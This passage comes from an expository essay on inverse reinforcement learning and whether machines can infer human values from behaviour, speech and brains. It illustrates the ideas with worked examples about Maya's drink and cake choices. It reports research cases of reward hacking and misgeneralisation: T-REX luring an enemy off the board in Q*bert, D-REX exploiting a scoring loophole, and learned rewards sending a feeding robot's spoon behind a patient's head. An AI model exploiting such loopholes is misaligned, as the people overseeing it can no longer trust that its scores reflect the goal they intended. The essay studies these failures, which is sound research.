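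Skalse and Abate needed a way to measure how far apart two reward functions are. Comparing the numbers directly would be misleading. Multiplying every reward by 100 changes the numbers a great deal but keeps the ranking of policies the same, and if all the rewards are tiny, a very small change in the numbers can reverse the ranking. They therefore remove the effects of shaping, redistribution and scale before comparing the functions. The distance is 0 if two functions rank policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if the functions are nearly unrelated, as most pairs are.

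On this measure, they again find an exact condition for the Boltzmann model. The inferred rewards are always within ε of the true ones if and only if the person behaves exactly like a Boltzmann-rational person whose rewards are within ε of her own. The model therefore works well only if slightly different preferences would explain her departures from it. Alice's procrastination does not meet this condition, because it looks like indifference to a task she cares about.

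Skalse and Abate also consider a person whose behaviour is always close to what the model predicts. The inferred rewards are guaranteed to be nearly right only if reward functions that are far apart always lead to clearly different behaviour. They prove that no continuous behavioural model has this property, including the Boltzmann and entropy models. For any positive limit on how far the behaviour deviates from the model's predictions, however small, the distance between the true and inferred rewards can be arbitrarily close to 1.

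Near-indifference is the simplest example. With β = 1, someone who values tea more than coffee by 0.001 chooses tea 50.025% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference chooses it 49.975% of the time. A deviation of 0.05 percentage points is enough to make one look like the other. The mistake hardly matters here, because neither of them loses more than 0.001 by getting the wrong drink. It would matter more if someone chose almost at random between important options, perhaps because she didn't understand them. Her β would then be very low, and a tiny change in her behaviour could conceal a strong preference.

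The result for discount rates is similar. However close the assumed rate is to the true one, the distance between the inferred and true rewards can be at least 0.5, so the inferred rewards may be nearly unrelated to what the person wants. This matters in practice because, as Skalse and Abate note, published estimates of people's discount rates vary widely. A slight error in the assumed probabilities of each action's outcomes can distort the inferred rewards just as much. A person's mistaken beliefs about these probabilities have the same effect, since people plan according to what they believe will happen.

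### How worried should we be about the worst case?

These theorems are about guarantees. A single pair of reward functions is enough to show that a model is not robust, even if the model works well for nearly all others. With more knowledge about the rewards, small errors can have small effects. Suppose an observer knows that Maya values coffee at 3 and tea at 2, knows how each affects her sleep, and has learned from her choices that tea is ahead by 0.8 overall. The only unknown is d, how bad a tired day is for her:

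2 − 3 + γ × (0.5 − 0.1) × d = 0.8

With the correct discount rate of 0.9, d is 5. An observer who assumes 0.99 gets 4.55, which is less than 10% too low. The theorem allows much larger errors because it doesn't limit Maya's possible rewards, which could include huge gains and losses that happen to cancel at her own discount rate.

Skalse and Abate acknowledge that considering only some reward functions may avoid the problem. For example, if the true rewards are probably simple and the algorithm looks for simple rewards, we could ask how robust the model is among simple reward functions alone. This works only if the true rewards are among those considered. We can list what is likely to matter in a choice between drinks, but nobody has such a list for everything a person cares about. Earlier attempts to rely on simplicity also had problems.

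The theorems therefore show that an accurate behavioural model is not, by itself, a reason to trust the rewards inferred with it, though they don't show that IRL usually fails. Skalse and Abate recommend that researchers examine the learned rewards carefully and combine behaviour with other sources of information. They also suggest using algorithms that are less sensitive to errors, such as one that Viano and colleagues (2021) designed for cases where the observer is wrong about the environment.

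### Letting foresight vary

Two 2026 papers try to reduce how much an algorithm assumes about the person it observes. Standard models assume that people plan indefinitely far ahead. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) allows for people who plan only a limited distance ahead, and further in some situations than in others.

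The method learns one reward function and several policies. Each policy adds up the rewards over a fixed number of steps, from two to ten in one of the tasks, and uses a learned estimate for everything later. A separate part of the system learns how much weight to give each policy in each situation. If someone looks two steps ahead when a car is close and ten when the road is clear, the system can represent this without assuming that her goals have changed.

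Researchers tested the system on recordings of people in two simulated road tasks. In one, 52 participants tried to cross a road on foot, and in the other, 47 tried to overtake cars on a motorway. The researchers kept some maps and traffic scenarios out of the training data and measured how often participants took the action to which the system gave the highest probability.

| Method | Crossing the road | Overtaking |
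|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL method | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One fixed planning distance | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Planning distances weighted once per episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Planning distances weighted in each situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Direct imitation, with no reward function | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Allowing foresight to vary clearly improved the predictions, though direct imitation still did better. The inferred rewards correlated with those from the standard method at about 0.75 in the first task and 0.86 in the second, while separate training runs of the same method correlated at between 0.80 and 0.88. A much better account of how people plan still led to fairly similar conclusions about what they wanted. The standard method may already have had the rewards roughly right, or both methods may share an error, and the correlations are consistent with either.

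Kim and colleagues also looked for independent evidence that the inferred foresight was real. In the first task, foresight varied less in participants who reported more anxiety, but the relationship was weak and no longer statistically significant once they controlled for task scores. In the second task, their measure of how foresight changed near other cars was only weakly reproducible between training runs. They propose a better test, putting the same person under time pressure to see whether the inferred foresight becomes shorter. If it did and the inferred rewards stayed the same, that would be evidence that the method can separate how someone plans from what she wants.

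### Replacing a model of errors with a limit on them

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do not model people's errors at all. They ask only for an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible result. Their method keeps every reward function under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits:

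best possible reward − demonstrator k's reward ≤ εₖ

Suppose the rewards for tea and coffee are not negative and add up to 1. Maya chooses tea 80% of the time, and we know that she loses at most 0.1 in reward per choice on average. If tea is better, she loses the difference between the drinks on 20% of her choices, so tea can be better by at most 0.5. If coffee is better, she loses the difference on 80% of her choices, so coffee can be better by at most 0.125. Suppose her sister has the same tastes, but chooses tea 95% of the time and loses at most 0.02 on average. The limits then narrow to 0.4 in favour of tea and about 0.02 in favour of coffee. This almost rules out a preference for coffee without assuming anything about why either of them makes mistakes.

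Adding a demonstrator either shrinks the set of possible reward functions or leaves it unchanged. Kim and colleagues prove that the remaining reward functions will be nearly right if some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to the best behaviour and the demonstrators' declared limits are small. The method can also work when every demonstrator is far from the best, but the demonstrators must then be varied enough that each seriously wrong reward function would put at least one of them over its limit, and the declared limits must be nearly exact for suitable reward functions. The researchers construct cases in which an entropy-based method and a method that ranks demonstrators both keep a fixed error, while the guaranteed error of their own method can be made arbitrarily small.

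In experiments with a grid world and with fine-tuning language models, the paper reports better results for its method than for the alternatives it tested. Some familiar problems remain. A reward function that makes everything equally good always satisfies the limits, so the method needs another rule to exclude it. The demonstrators must also have the same rewards, which is reasonable for people performing one task but not for people with different values.

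The limits have to be correct. If tea is really better by 0.3, Maya loses 0.06 on average, so someone who thought too highly of her and set her limit at 0.02 would exclude her true preferences. To apply the method to her whole life, we would have to say how far she falls short of the best life available to her, by her own values, before we knew those values. We could choose a very generous limit to avoid excluding her true preferences, but we would then learn very little from her behaviour about what she wants.

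## Can a system learn from people and then do better than they did?

Ambitious value learning would require a system to do better than the people it learned from. Several programs have outperformed their demonstrators on some tasks, but in each case the designers supplied information or made an assumption about what counted as better.

### Why accurate prediction leads to imitation

Christiano points out that accuracy alone, which makes a model better in most of machine learning, won't let a machine outperform people, because a perfectly accurate model of a person takes us "exactly to human mimicry and no farther". If Maya eats cake on nine nights out of ten, a machine that acts on perfect predictions of her will serve it just as often. To do better, it needs information about which of her habits to keep and which to drop. Only the part of the model that describes her mistakes contains this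 information, so Christiano calls that part "the main affair".

*Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same limit as a performance "ceiling" that the quality of the demonstrations sets even for perfect imitation. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, adds that learners can pick up an expert's errors, particularly in unusual cases. Inferring a reward function doesn't remove the ceiling by itself, because standard IRL looks for rewards under which the demonstrator's behaviour is nearly optimal, and a system that maximises those rewards will behave much like the demonstrator.

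Machines that only match people could still be very useful, since they might work faster and cost less. In *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, Shah gives an economic reason for wanting more. If safe methods can't exceed human performance, he expects people to use unsafe methods that can. Such methods already exist for tasks with a clear score, and reinforcement learning has produced superhuman players of chess and Go. Shah's argument is strongest where whoever makes a slightly better decision gets all the reward, as in stock trading. It is a prediction about what developers will do, so it gives a reason to want ambitious value learning without showing that it will work.

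### Knowing which things are good

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm for apprenticeship learning tries to match the expert on every feature that might matter, such as speed or the number of collisions. It therefore guarantees that the apprentice will do almost as well as the expert, but also almost as badly. In 2007, Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, removed the upper limit by treating the problem as a game. The apprentice chooses a policy π, and an opponent chooses the weights w that make this policy look as bad as possible next to the expert's policy, E:

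v* = max over π of min over w of [w · μ(π) − w · μ(E)]

Here μ lists the discounted total of each feature that a policy produces. The opponent cannot choose negative weights, because the designers have defined every feature so that more of it is better. The apprentice can always get zero by matching the expert. If some policy produces more of every feature than the expert's policy does, that policy is better whatever the true weights are, and v* is above zero.

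Suppose Maya drinks coffee every day, and a machine knows that she likes the taste and dislikes being tired, but not how much either matters to her. It can conclude that decaf would be better for her, because decaf tastes of coffee and leaves her tired less often. But it can't tell whether tea would be better than coffee, because with tea she would lose some of the taste and sleep better.

Syed and Schapire tested both algorithms in a simple driving simulator with a three-lane motorway. They defined the features so that speed was good, while collisions and leaving the road were bad.

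| Expert | Expert's driving | Abbeel and Ng's algorithm | Syed and Schapire's algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and indifferent to collisions | Fast, 1.1 collisions per second | Same as the expert | Fast, 0.5 collisions per second |
| Tries to hit cars and leave the road | Slow, 2.23 collisions and 8 departures from the road per second | Same as the expert | Medium speed, no collisions or departures |
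| No expert | – | – | Medium speed, no collisions or departures |

The new algorithm drove much better than the bad expert, but it drove just as well with no expert. The improvement came from what the designers had told it about speed and collisions. When designers don't know whether a feature is good or bad, Syed and Schapire advise them to include both the feature and its negative. If they do this for every feature, v* falls to zero and the apprentice goes back to imitating the expert. Much of what people care about is good at some times and bad at others. Maya might enjoy a quiet house on some evenings and feel lonely in it on others.

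### Extrapolating from ranked failures

Someone who can't do a task well may still be able to tell a bad attempt from a worse one. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) uses such rankings in a method called T-REX. The method trains a neural network to assign a reward to every state so that higher-ranked attempts get higher total rewards. It links these totals to the rankings by applying the Boltzmann formula, with β = 1, to whole attempts instead of single choices.

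A ranking rules out a reward of zero everywhere. It can also indicate how to improve on the best attempt. If a robot that walks 10 metres ranks above one that walks 5, the network may learn to reward distance, and a robot trained on that reward can then try to walk 50.

For each of eight Atari games, Brown and colleagues recorded 12 playthroughs by a program at different stages of its training and ranked them by their true scores. The network saw the screen with the score covered. T-REX then beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games. It scored 221 in Breakout, compared with 32 for the best demonstration, and 587 in Enduro, compared with 84. In the eighth game, Hero, it scored 0, although one demonstration had reached 13,235. It also outperformed the demonstrators with two of three simulated robots. These results are from 2019 and the games are much older, so their value now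 is as proof that a system can learn a goal from demonstrators who are far from achieving it.

T-REX did less well when people supplied the demonstrations or the rankings. Given recordings of novice players, again ranked by true score, it beat the best human game in three of five cases. Online workers who compared pairs of recordings of the programs agreed with the true ranking between 63% and 88% of the time, depending on the game. Using the workers' rankings, T-REX outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

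A high score does not prove that the system learned the right reward. In Q*bert, T-REX scored more than 32,000 against a best demonstration of 800, yet its learned reward predicted the true scores of new games poorly. The system had found a repeatable trick that appeared in none of the demonstrations, which was to lure an enemy off the edge of the board. In Pong, the learned reward was higher for long games without a clear winner. The researchers could detect these problems because the games have built-in scores.

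Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, then generated the rankings automatically. Their method, D-REX, copies the demonstrator's policy and mixes random actions into the copy. It assumes that behaviour gets worse as the share of random actions rises, and ranks the results accordingly. D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, though in Q*bert it did so by exploiting a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. Excluding Q*bert, it improved on the best demonstration by an average of 39% across the Atari games.

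D-REX's assumption is reasonable for someone whose mistakes are random. Even plain copying may do slightly better than such a person, according to the same paper. If a driver usually takes the right exit but sometimes takes one of several wrong ones, a system can improve on her by always taking the exit she takes most often. But D-REX's assumption fails when mistakes are habitual. If Maya eats cake every night, mixing in random actions makes her skip it on some nights. D-REX would rank those nights lower and treat midnight cake as good for her.

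Other researchers have also questioned the assumption. *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (2020) estimates from data how performance changes with noise, and reports results 87.5% better than D-REX's on average in three robot tasks. According to *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), performance may not fall steadily with noise in more complex domains. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) instead describes a system that also seeks out states it has little information about. This method outperforms demonstrators partly because, according to the paper, the true rewards in its tasks happen to favour novelty. That is plausible in a video game, where progress often means seeing something new, but people may have good reasons to prefer familiar things, such as the same breakfast every day.

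### When extrapolation fails

The D-REX paper also gives a condition that guarantees an improvement on the demonstrator:

best possible total reward − demonstrator's total reward > d + 2ε / (1 − γ)

Here ε is the largest error in the learned reward for any state, and d is the distance between the features produced by the system's policy and those produced by the best policy. Suppose d is zero and the discount rate γ is 0.99. If ε is 0.01, the system is certain to do better than any demonstrator whose total reward is more than 2 below the best possible. If ε is 0.1, the guarantee requires a shortfall of more than 20.

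The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a system may do better than its demonstrator without meeting it. But to check the condition, we would need to know the largest error in any state, including states that no demonstrator reached. *Imitating the Imperfect* warns that both T-REX and D-REX can have problems in such states, because they first learn a reward function and then optimise it without correcting it.

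Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed how serious this can be in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They trained reward functions on more than 50,000 comparisons of simulated robots' behaviour, labelled using a known true reward. They then trained one set of robots on the learned rewards and another on the true ones.

| Task | New comparisons predicted correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
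|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

For the feeding robot, we can count the spoon's distance from the mouth as positive in front of the face and negative behind it. Nearly all the training examples had the spoon in front, where a smaller number means the spoon is closer to the mouth, so the network learned to reward smaller numbers. It therefore gave −10 centimetres a higher reward than zero, and the robot tried to move the spoon behind the patient's head.

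The learned rewards had passed the usual test of predicting comparisons that were not used in training. But those comparisons resembled the training ones, and the trained robots went into states that neither set covered. The robots had not simply failed to maximise the learned rewards, either. In the reaching task, an arm that folded up and spun scored about 45 on the learned reward, while an arm trained on the true reward scored about 3.

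The same kind of error occurs when a system learns to act from a true reward. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes CoinRun, a game in which the coin is always on the right during training. A system can learn to run right rather than to get the coin, and nobody will notice until the coin is somewhere else.

Tien and colleagues recommend more varied data and further questions during training. This should work for the spoon, because the patient would complain immediately. It is harder when people can't easily judge the new behaviour, which will often be true if the system is better at the task than they are.

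### People who are still learning

T-REX needs a ranking, but the order in which attempts were made can sometimes serve as one. When Brown and colleagues ranked the simulated robots' attempts from earliest to latest, the results were mostly about as good as with true rankings. This works only if the learner improves over time. If Maya has been eating cake more often since last year, the same method would rank her recent nights as better.

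*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), which Russell co-authored, studies what an observer can infer from someone who is still finding out what she likes. In one example, a viewer tries several kinds of film before deciding that she prefers thrillers. After each film she knows how much she enjoyed it, but the observer sees only what she chose.

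They first consider a "no-regret" learner, one whose average loss, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks towards zero.

A system can do almost as well as this viewer by assuming that her last choice is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0, and so always repeating that choice. If rewards are between 0 and 1, its total loss is at most 1 more than hers. If the choice depends on the situation, the system can repeat her last choice in each situation and lose at most 1 more than she does per situation.

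However, the observer can't use this rule to learn how she ranks the other films, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee more. Their proof uses someone who makes the same choice every time. Suppose Maya can have tea, coffee or water and always has tea. Tea might be worth 1 to her and the others 0, or all three might be worth 1/3. She loses nothing by choosing tea in either case, so she counts as a no-regret learner in both, and the observer can't tell which is true. In one of the two cases, the observer's error must average at least about 0.41 per round, however long the observer watches, where error is the straight-line distance between the true list of rewards and the observer's estimate.

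Knowing Maya's best choice is enough as long as nothing changes. If the shop runs out of tea, the observer doesn't know whether to buy coffee or whether she would mind having water. A machine that could change how the drinks affect her sleep would have the same problem, because the best choice might then be one she has never made. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say that identifying the best action "might not be very useful in practice", and that we may want rewards that still lead to good behaviour in a different environment.

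An observer can learn more if the person gradually approaches Boltzmann behaviour. She chooses according to her current estimates of the rewards, and these estimates approach the true rewards over time. To estimate how the rewards differ, the observer counts how often she has made each choice, takes logarithms and divides by β. If β is 1 and Maya eventually settles on tea 80% of the time, the true difference between tea and coffee is again 1.39. Suppose she is still learning for the first 100 afternoons and picks tea only half the time. After 1,000 afternoons, tea makes up 77% of her choices and the estimated difference is 1.21. After 10,000, it is 1.37. The observer doesn't need to know when she was still learning, because her later choices eventually outnumber the early ones.

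The observer needs to know β, and Maya has to try every option. The guarantee also gets weaker as her rarest choice becomes rarer, and it doesn't cover situations she has never been in. When choices have later consequences, the method estimates Q-values instead of rewards. It can compare only actions within the same situation, so it can't detect potential shaping. Two further claims about how quickly an observer could match her eventual pattern of choices are still conjectures.

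Other work shows that watching someone learn can be an advantage. In 1998, Russell asked whether an observer could determine a reward function "by observation during, rather than after, learning". *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (2021) found that exploration gives more information about rewards than the best policy alone. If Maya tried coffee thirty times before giving it up, she probably liked it nearly as much as tea, whereas giving it up after one sip suggests she liked it much less. This is compatible with the impossibility proof because the learner in that proof always chooses the same thing and never explores.

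Every method for learning from people who are still finding out what they like needs an assumption about how they learn. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) contrasts this problem with standard IRL, which assumes people already know how good their options are. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) assumes that the agent learns slowly and that the observer knows how fast. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) assumes less about the learner's exact method, but aims only to recover what the learner believes about the rewards. For example, if Maya gave up coffee because her first cup was badly made, an observer can learn that she thinks she dislikes coffee, but not that she is wrong.

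### From familiar situations to new ones

People often choose well when they face the same choice many times and soon see the result. Maya has had thousands of afternoons to learn which drink she prefers. Most people choose a career only a few times, and nobody has chosen among the options that a much more capable machine might create. A machine that relied on Maya's skill at choosing drinks to infer what she wants in an entirely new situation could be wrong, even if it understood all her past choices.

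Suppose a machine could extend people's lives to 200 years. Someone who exercises and saves for old age might value every additional year, or might only want to live long enough to see her grandchildren grow up. These two goals lead to nearly the same behaviour in a life of 80 years, but to different choices about the next 120. We could offer her the treatment and see what she does, but she would have no experience with this choice, so we would have little reason to expect her to get it right.

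### From driving to designing a city

An approach that works for one task may also fail at another, even when neither task is new. People have designed cities for thousands of years, but Christiano doubts that an approach that works for driving would work for city design, because the consequences of a city plan are not confined to a simple domain.

The other methods in this section are also easier to apply to driving than to city planning. Engineers can say in advance that collisions are bad, and anyone can rank a smooth journey above a crash. Higher population density in a city is not clearly good or bad, because it might support better buses but leave less room for gardens. If a planner puts a motorway through a neighbourhood, she may have cared more about traffic than about the residents, or she may not have foreseen the effect on them. The full results may take decades to appear, so she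 has little chance to learn from them and try again.

A machine could still improve a city plan in some respects without knowing everything that people want. If one design is cheaper, safer and quicker to travel through than another, and otherwise identical, it is better under any reasonable weighting of those goals. But most difficult decisions involve goals that conflict. Christiano allows that IRL in simple domains might become a building block for a more general solution, but he thinks this will require new ideas.

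### Could simulated lives supply the missing evidence?

The simulated worlds that Shah allows for could show what people would do in situations nobody has faced, but not which of their choices were mistakes. People would also need time in a simulated world to learn what was good for them there, and the longer they stayed, the more their values might change.

In *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, Shah includes a reader's two-stage proposal for dealing with this. The machine would first find out how people want to live while they work out what they value. They might ask for a safe place to think and talk with others, with some help from the machine but no pressure. The machine would then work out which future lives fit this description and learn the full utility function only from those.

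Shah replied that the proposal still contains a model of people's mistakes. It treats everything they do as possibly mistaken, except what they say about how they want their lives to go. He thought this model was better than most and could work, but might also be wrong. For example, people might ask for freedom from manipulation when they would be better off letting the machine argue with them about their values. The reader agreed, saying they were "almost certainly" mistaken about such things and wanted this freedom only because they lacked a safe way to let a machine make its case. Shah still thought the machine might find a utility function close enough to the right one for the future to go very well.

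The proposal also relies on people being able to work out their values if they have enough time and support. A commenter on *Future directions for ambitious value learning* asked whether a machine could watch people try to solve philosophical problems and then become better at it than they are. Shah thought this looked hard and that the literature had not yet addressed it. T-REX could outperform its demonstrators because someone could rank their attempts, but philosophers who disagree about a moral question will often disagree about which attempts to answer it were good.

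## Can speech, brains or language models supply what behaviour leaves out?

Maya's flatmate can ask her what she wants as well as watch what she does, and on most mornings she tells him she wishes she had left the cake alone. He also knows what it is like to give in when tired, and he has heard and read about many other people who did. Researchers have proposed giving machines similar evidence from what people say, how their minds reach decisions, and language models trained on human writing. Each proposal needs an assumption about how the evidence relates to what people want.

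### Treating a statement as a choice

Asking Maya doesn't avoid the impossibility theorem, because a complete record of her behaviour already includes everything she would say. A machine still needs a rule for predicting what she says from what she wants. Jeon and colleagues provide one by treating a statement as a choice among the things a person could have said. They link each sentence to the behaviours that would comply with it and then apply the Boltzmann formula, so the better those behaviours are for her on average, the more likely she is to say the sentence.

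Suppose a machine is about to make coffee and Maya says, "No coffee." The machine could comply by making tea or by making nothing. Suppose also that getting what she wants is worth 1 to Maya and anything else is worth 0, that β is 5, and that the only other things she could have said were "Coffee, please" and "Nothing, thanks". She would say "No coffee" 86% of the time if she wanted tea, but only 7.5% of the time if she wanted nothing, because "Nothing, thanks" would be clearer. A machine that had thought the two equally likely should now favour tea by about 11 to 1.

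This inference depends on the list of sentences Maya could have said. If the list also included "Tea, please", she would be equally likely to say "No coffee" whether she wanted tea or nothing, so hearing it would not help the machine tell which she wanted. Jeon and colleagues warn that a machine may be wrong about the options a person had in mind and may then infer the wrong reward.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed that an AI treat a written objective as evidence of what people want. When a company tells a scheduling program to minimise delivery times, the program can infer what the company wants under the conditions its managers had in mind. If nobody there had imagined 20-hour shifts, the program can't infer much from the instruction about whether they would accept them. It then remains uncertain about unfamiliar cases, which is safer than taking the objective literally, but it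 needs other evidence to resolve the uncertainty.

Jeon and colleagues combine what a person says and does by multiplying the probabilities of each statement and action, with a separate β for each kind of evidence. Suppose β is 1 for Maya's actions, and eating cake at midnight is either 1.39 better or 1.39 worse for her than leaving it. Each slice she eats quadruples the odds that eating it is better, and each slice she leaves divides them by four. If she eats cake on six nights and leaves it on one, the odds are 1,024 to 1 that eating it is better. She then says, "I don't want to eat cake at midnight." If β is also 1 for her words, the odds fall to 256 to 1. If β is 10 for her words, the odds become 1,024 to 1 that eating it is worse.

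So the machine's conclusion depends on how much more reliable her words are than her actions, and it can't learn that from either. The formula also treats each night as separate evidence, although all six slices may come from one habit. After ten such weeks, her actions would outweigh a single statement even with a β of 10. Jeon and colleagues caution that a machine with a wrong model of people might infer a worse reward function than a designer could write by hand.

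The kind of feedback a person chooses to give can also be a source of information. If someone switches a robot off when they could have corrected it, that suggests a correction would not have been enough. By the same reasoning, if Maya asks her flatmate to hide the cake, she probably doesn't trust herself to leave it alone. Her request is better evidence that eating the cake would be a mistake than watching her eat for another night, but to use it, a machine has to assume that she asks for such help only when she needs it.

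### When words and deeds disagree

In *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, Shah suggested assuming that what people say and what they do should mostly agree, and adding rules for when they don't. He was optimistic about this but knew of no work that had tried to resolve such conflicts in practice. He pointed to the post *Acknowledging Human Preference Types to Support Value Learning*, which proposes some rules but does not test them on data.

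The post distinguishes liking (the pleasure someone feels), wanting (what moves them to act) and approving (what they think they should do). An addict may still want a drug that he no longer likes, and many people approve of a hobby and enjoy it but rarely do it. The post suggests using facial expressions to measure liking, IRL to measure wanting and people's own ratings to measure approving, so IRL would measure only one of three things that might matter.

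A machine would then have to combine them. Suppose Maya's scores, on a common scale from −10 to 10, are as follows:

| Situation | Liking | Wanting | Approving | Average | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She eats the cake | 8 | 9 | −6 | 3.7 | −6 |
| She sees the cake and leaves it | −3 | −8 | 7 | −1.3 | −8 |
| There is no cake in the house | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 0 |

A machine that maximises the average will serve her cake. One that follows her approval will put the cake in front of her so that she can leave it, and one that avoids very low scores will stop buying it. The post has a similar example about Bob, who is on a diet. Two of the post's three rules favour the outcome in which he sees sugar and eats it, and the third favours the outcome in which he never sees any.

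The post recommends choosing a rule case by case, perhaps by asking people how they want their preferences combined. It also suggests that a machine could treat a conflict between the measures as a warning that one of them is wrong, and ask the person about it. This seems sensible for a household assistant, which can wait for an answer. But the machine would then depend on the person's answer, which is another statement that might be mistaken.

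In *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024) tested rules for such conflicts on data from a 2020 survey for the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. The 1,376 participants divided 100 points among six options for the municipality's energy policy, and 876 explained at least one choice in writing. Annotators marked the values that each explanation mentioned. Liscio and colleagues then estimated how each person ranked five values: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation and self-determination.

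Their simplest method used only the points. It scored each value by adding up the points of all the options that a table listed it as relevant to. Cost-effectiveness was relevant to every option, so it came first or tied for first for every participant, whatever they had chosen.

Other methods used the explanations to correct this table for each person. They relied on a claim by the philosopher Samuel Scheffler that someone who values a thing treats it as a reason when deciding what to do. If someone gave 30 points to generating energy in a few large sites but wrote only about protecting the landscape, the method would stop counting those points towards cost-effectiveness.

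Two evaluators who knew the survey read participants' choices and explanations, and judged which of two values mattered more to each person. Where the evaluators agreed, a method that combined choices with explanations matched their judgement 2.64 times as often as one that used choices alone. Explanations alone did nearly as well as the combination.

These results are encouraging, but the test favoured methods that rely on explanations, because the evaluators had read the same explanations. Liscio and colleagues also selected pairs of values on which their methods disagreed, which probably made the difference between the methods look larger than it would be across all pairs. The evaluators gave the same answer in only 122 (45%) of the 269 comparisons they both judged. Nobody asked the participants which ranking was right, although Liscio and colleagues say that asking them would be the most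 effective check.

The rule also assumes that people thought about their values before choosing. Liscio and colleagues mention the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's view that moral choices come from intuition, but set it aside because they were studying deliberation. If Haidt is right about a particular choice, the person may have made up their explanation afterwards. Maya might likewise express regret in the morning because she thinks a sensible person would.

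Liscio and colleagues also tested whether a system could improve its estimates by questioning the people whose words and choices differed most. They simulated the questioning by giving the system annotators' labels for those people's explanations. Choosing people this way worked no better than choosing them at random. The people selected tended to have written less than average, so some of the apparent conflicts probably arose because they had left things out of their explanations.

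The two-stage proposal described earlier also gives what people say priority over what they do, but only about how they would like to live while they work out their values. This avoids having to decide how far to trust their statements on other subjects, but Shah's worry that people could be mistaken about this one too still applies.

A commenter on *Future directions for ambitious value learning* asked whether a machine could treat what it learns as "interim" values, which people hold while still working out what they really care about. If Maya asked the machine to keep cake out of the house, it would, but it would allow that she might later decide her guilt was the real problem. Shah thought it might be enough for the machine to be uncertain about her utility function and expect her to make systematic mistakes. He agreed that the problem looked hard.

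### How people reach their decisions

Sometimes knowing how a person decides is enough to recognise a mistake. Carlson and colleagues (2005) showed three-year-olds a tray with five treats and a tray with two, and told them they would get the tray they did not point at. The children often pointed at the five treats, although they understood that this would get them only two. A machine that learned only from the results would infer that they preferred fewer treats. Psychologists use the task to measure self-control, and the children more plausibly wanted the five treats but couldn't stop themselves pointing at them.

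A reader of Christiano's post on goal inference proposed a general version of this idea, in which a machine assumes that people have limited computing power. Suppose someone refuses to shoot himself in the foot, but is later shot in the foot as a penalty for wrongly answering whether a distant digit of pi is even. If he knew the penalty in advance, a machine that assumed perfect rationality would infer that he wanted to be shot the second time. A machine that accounted for the difficulty of the calculation would rely on his first choice instead. This approach helps with mistakes people make because a problem is hard, but it doesn't explain why people fail to leave a slice of cake alone, which takes little computing power. Someone replied in the same discussion that the real difficulty, still unsolved, was what probabilities to assume for different goals and decision procedures.

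Evidence from the brain might help a machine interpret behaviour driven by temptation. *Acknowledging Human Preference Types to Support Value Learning* associates wanting with dopamine and liking with endorphins, and cites neuroscientific work by Berridge and colleagues that treats wanting and liking as distinct. If a scan showed that Maya strongly wanted midnight cake but hardly enjoyed it, that would be evidence against her eating it for pleasure. But it wouldn't show that she was wrong to eat it. People also do work that they neither like nor want in this sense, and a machine that treated all such behaviour as a mistake would stop them from doing things they think worthwhile.

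A brain scan might also reveal desires that never affect behaviour. One commenter on Christiano's post imagined a person with two desires, one of which has no effect on what she does, so no record of her actions could reveal it. Another commenter asked how anyone inspecting her brain could tell that this desire was a real goal and not a pretence.

For reasons like these, a commenter on *Future directions for ambitious value learning* wanted researchers to work out what human values are and how the brain represents them before trying to write a utility function, and cited Sotala (2016) and Sarma and Hay (2017) as examples of this approach. One aim is to understand how people revise their values when their picture of the world changes. Legislators did something like this when they had to decide whether laws written for letters should cover email. Observed choices alone cannot prepare a machine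 for situations that nobody has faced. A theory of how people revise their values could help, though the machine would still need a way to tell which revisions were improvements.

Armstrong, whose theorem shows that behaviour is not enough, has also proposed building a utility function from what goes on in people's minds. He starts with what he calls partial preferences, which are comparisons a person makes in her mental model of the world between situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich or poor. The theorem does not apply to these comparisons because they are part of how she thinks, not just of what she does.

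Most people are thinking about very few things at any moment, so the machine would have to ask questions to find the rest. Questions can also change or even create preferences. Armstrong therefore limits them to short hypothetical ones that don't put the person in an unusual state of mind. The machine would then do the following:

1. Estimate how strongly the person holds each partial preference.
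2. Group similar preferences and extend them to new situations.
3. Adjust their weights to reflect what she would like her preferences to be.
4. Add them up.

Suppose Maya's desire for cake at midnight has a weight of 5 and her desire to sleep well has a weight of 4. If she can have only one, the sum is higher with the cake. But if she also wants to care less about cravings caused by tiredness, and this halves the weight of the craving to 2.5, the sum is higher with sleep. The machine can then use her preferences about her own preferences to tell which of her actions were mistakes, without a separate list of human biases.

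Armstrong's method can also correct for false beliefs. If someone wants to date a particular person only because he thinks it would make him happy and respected, the machine records happiness and respect as his goals. It would steer him away from the relationship if he was wrong about its effects.

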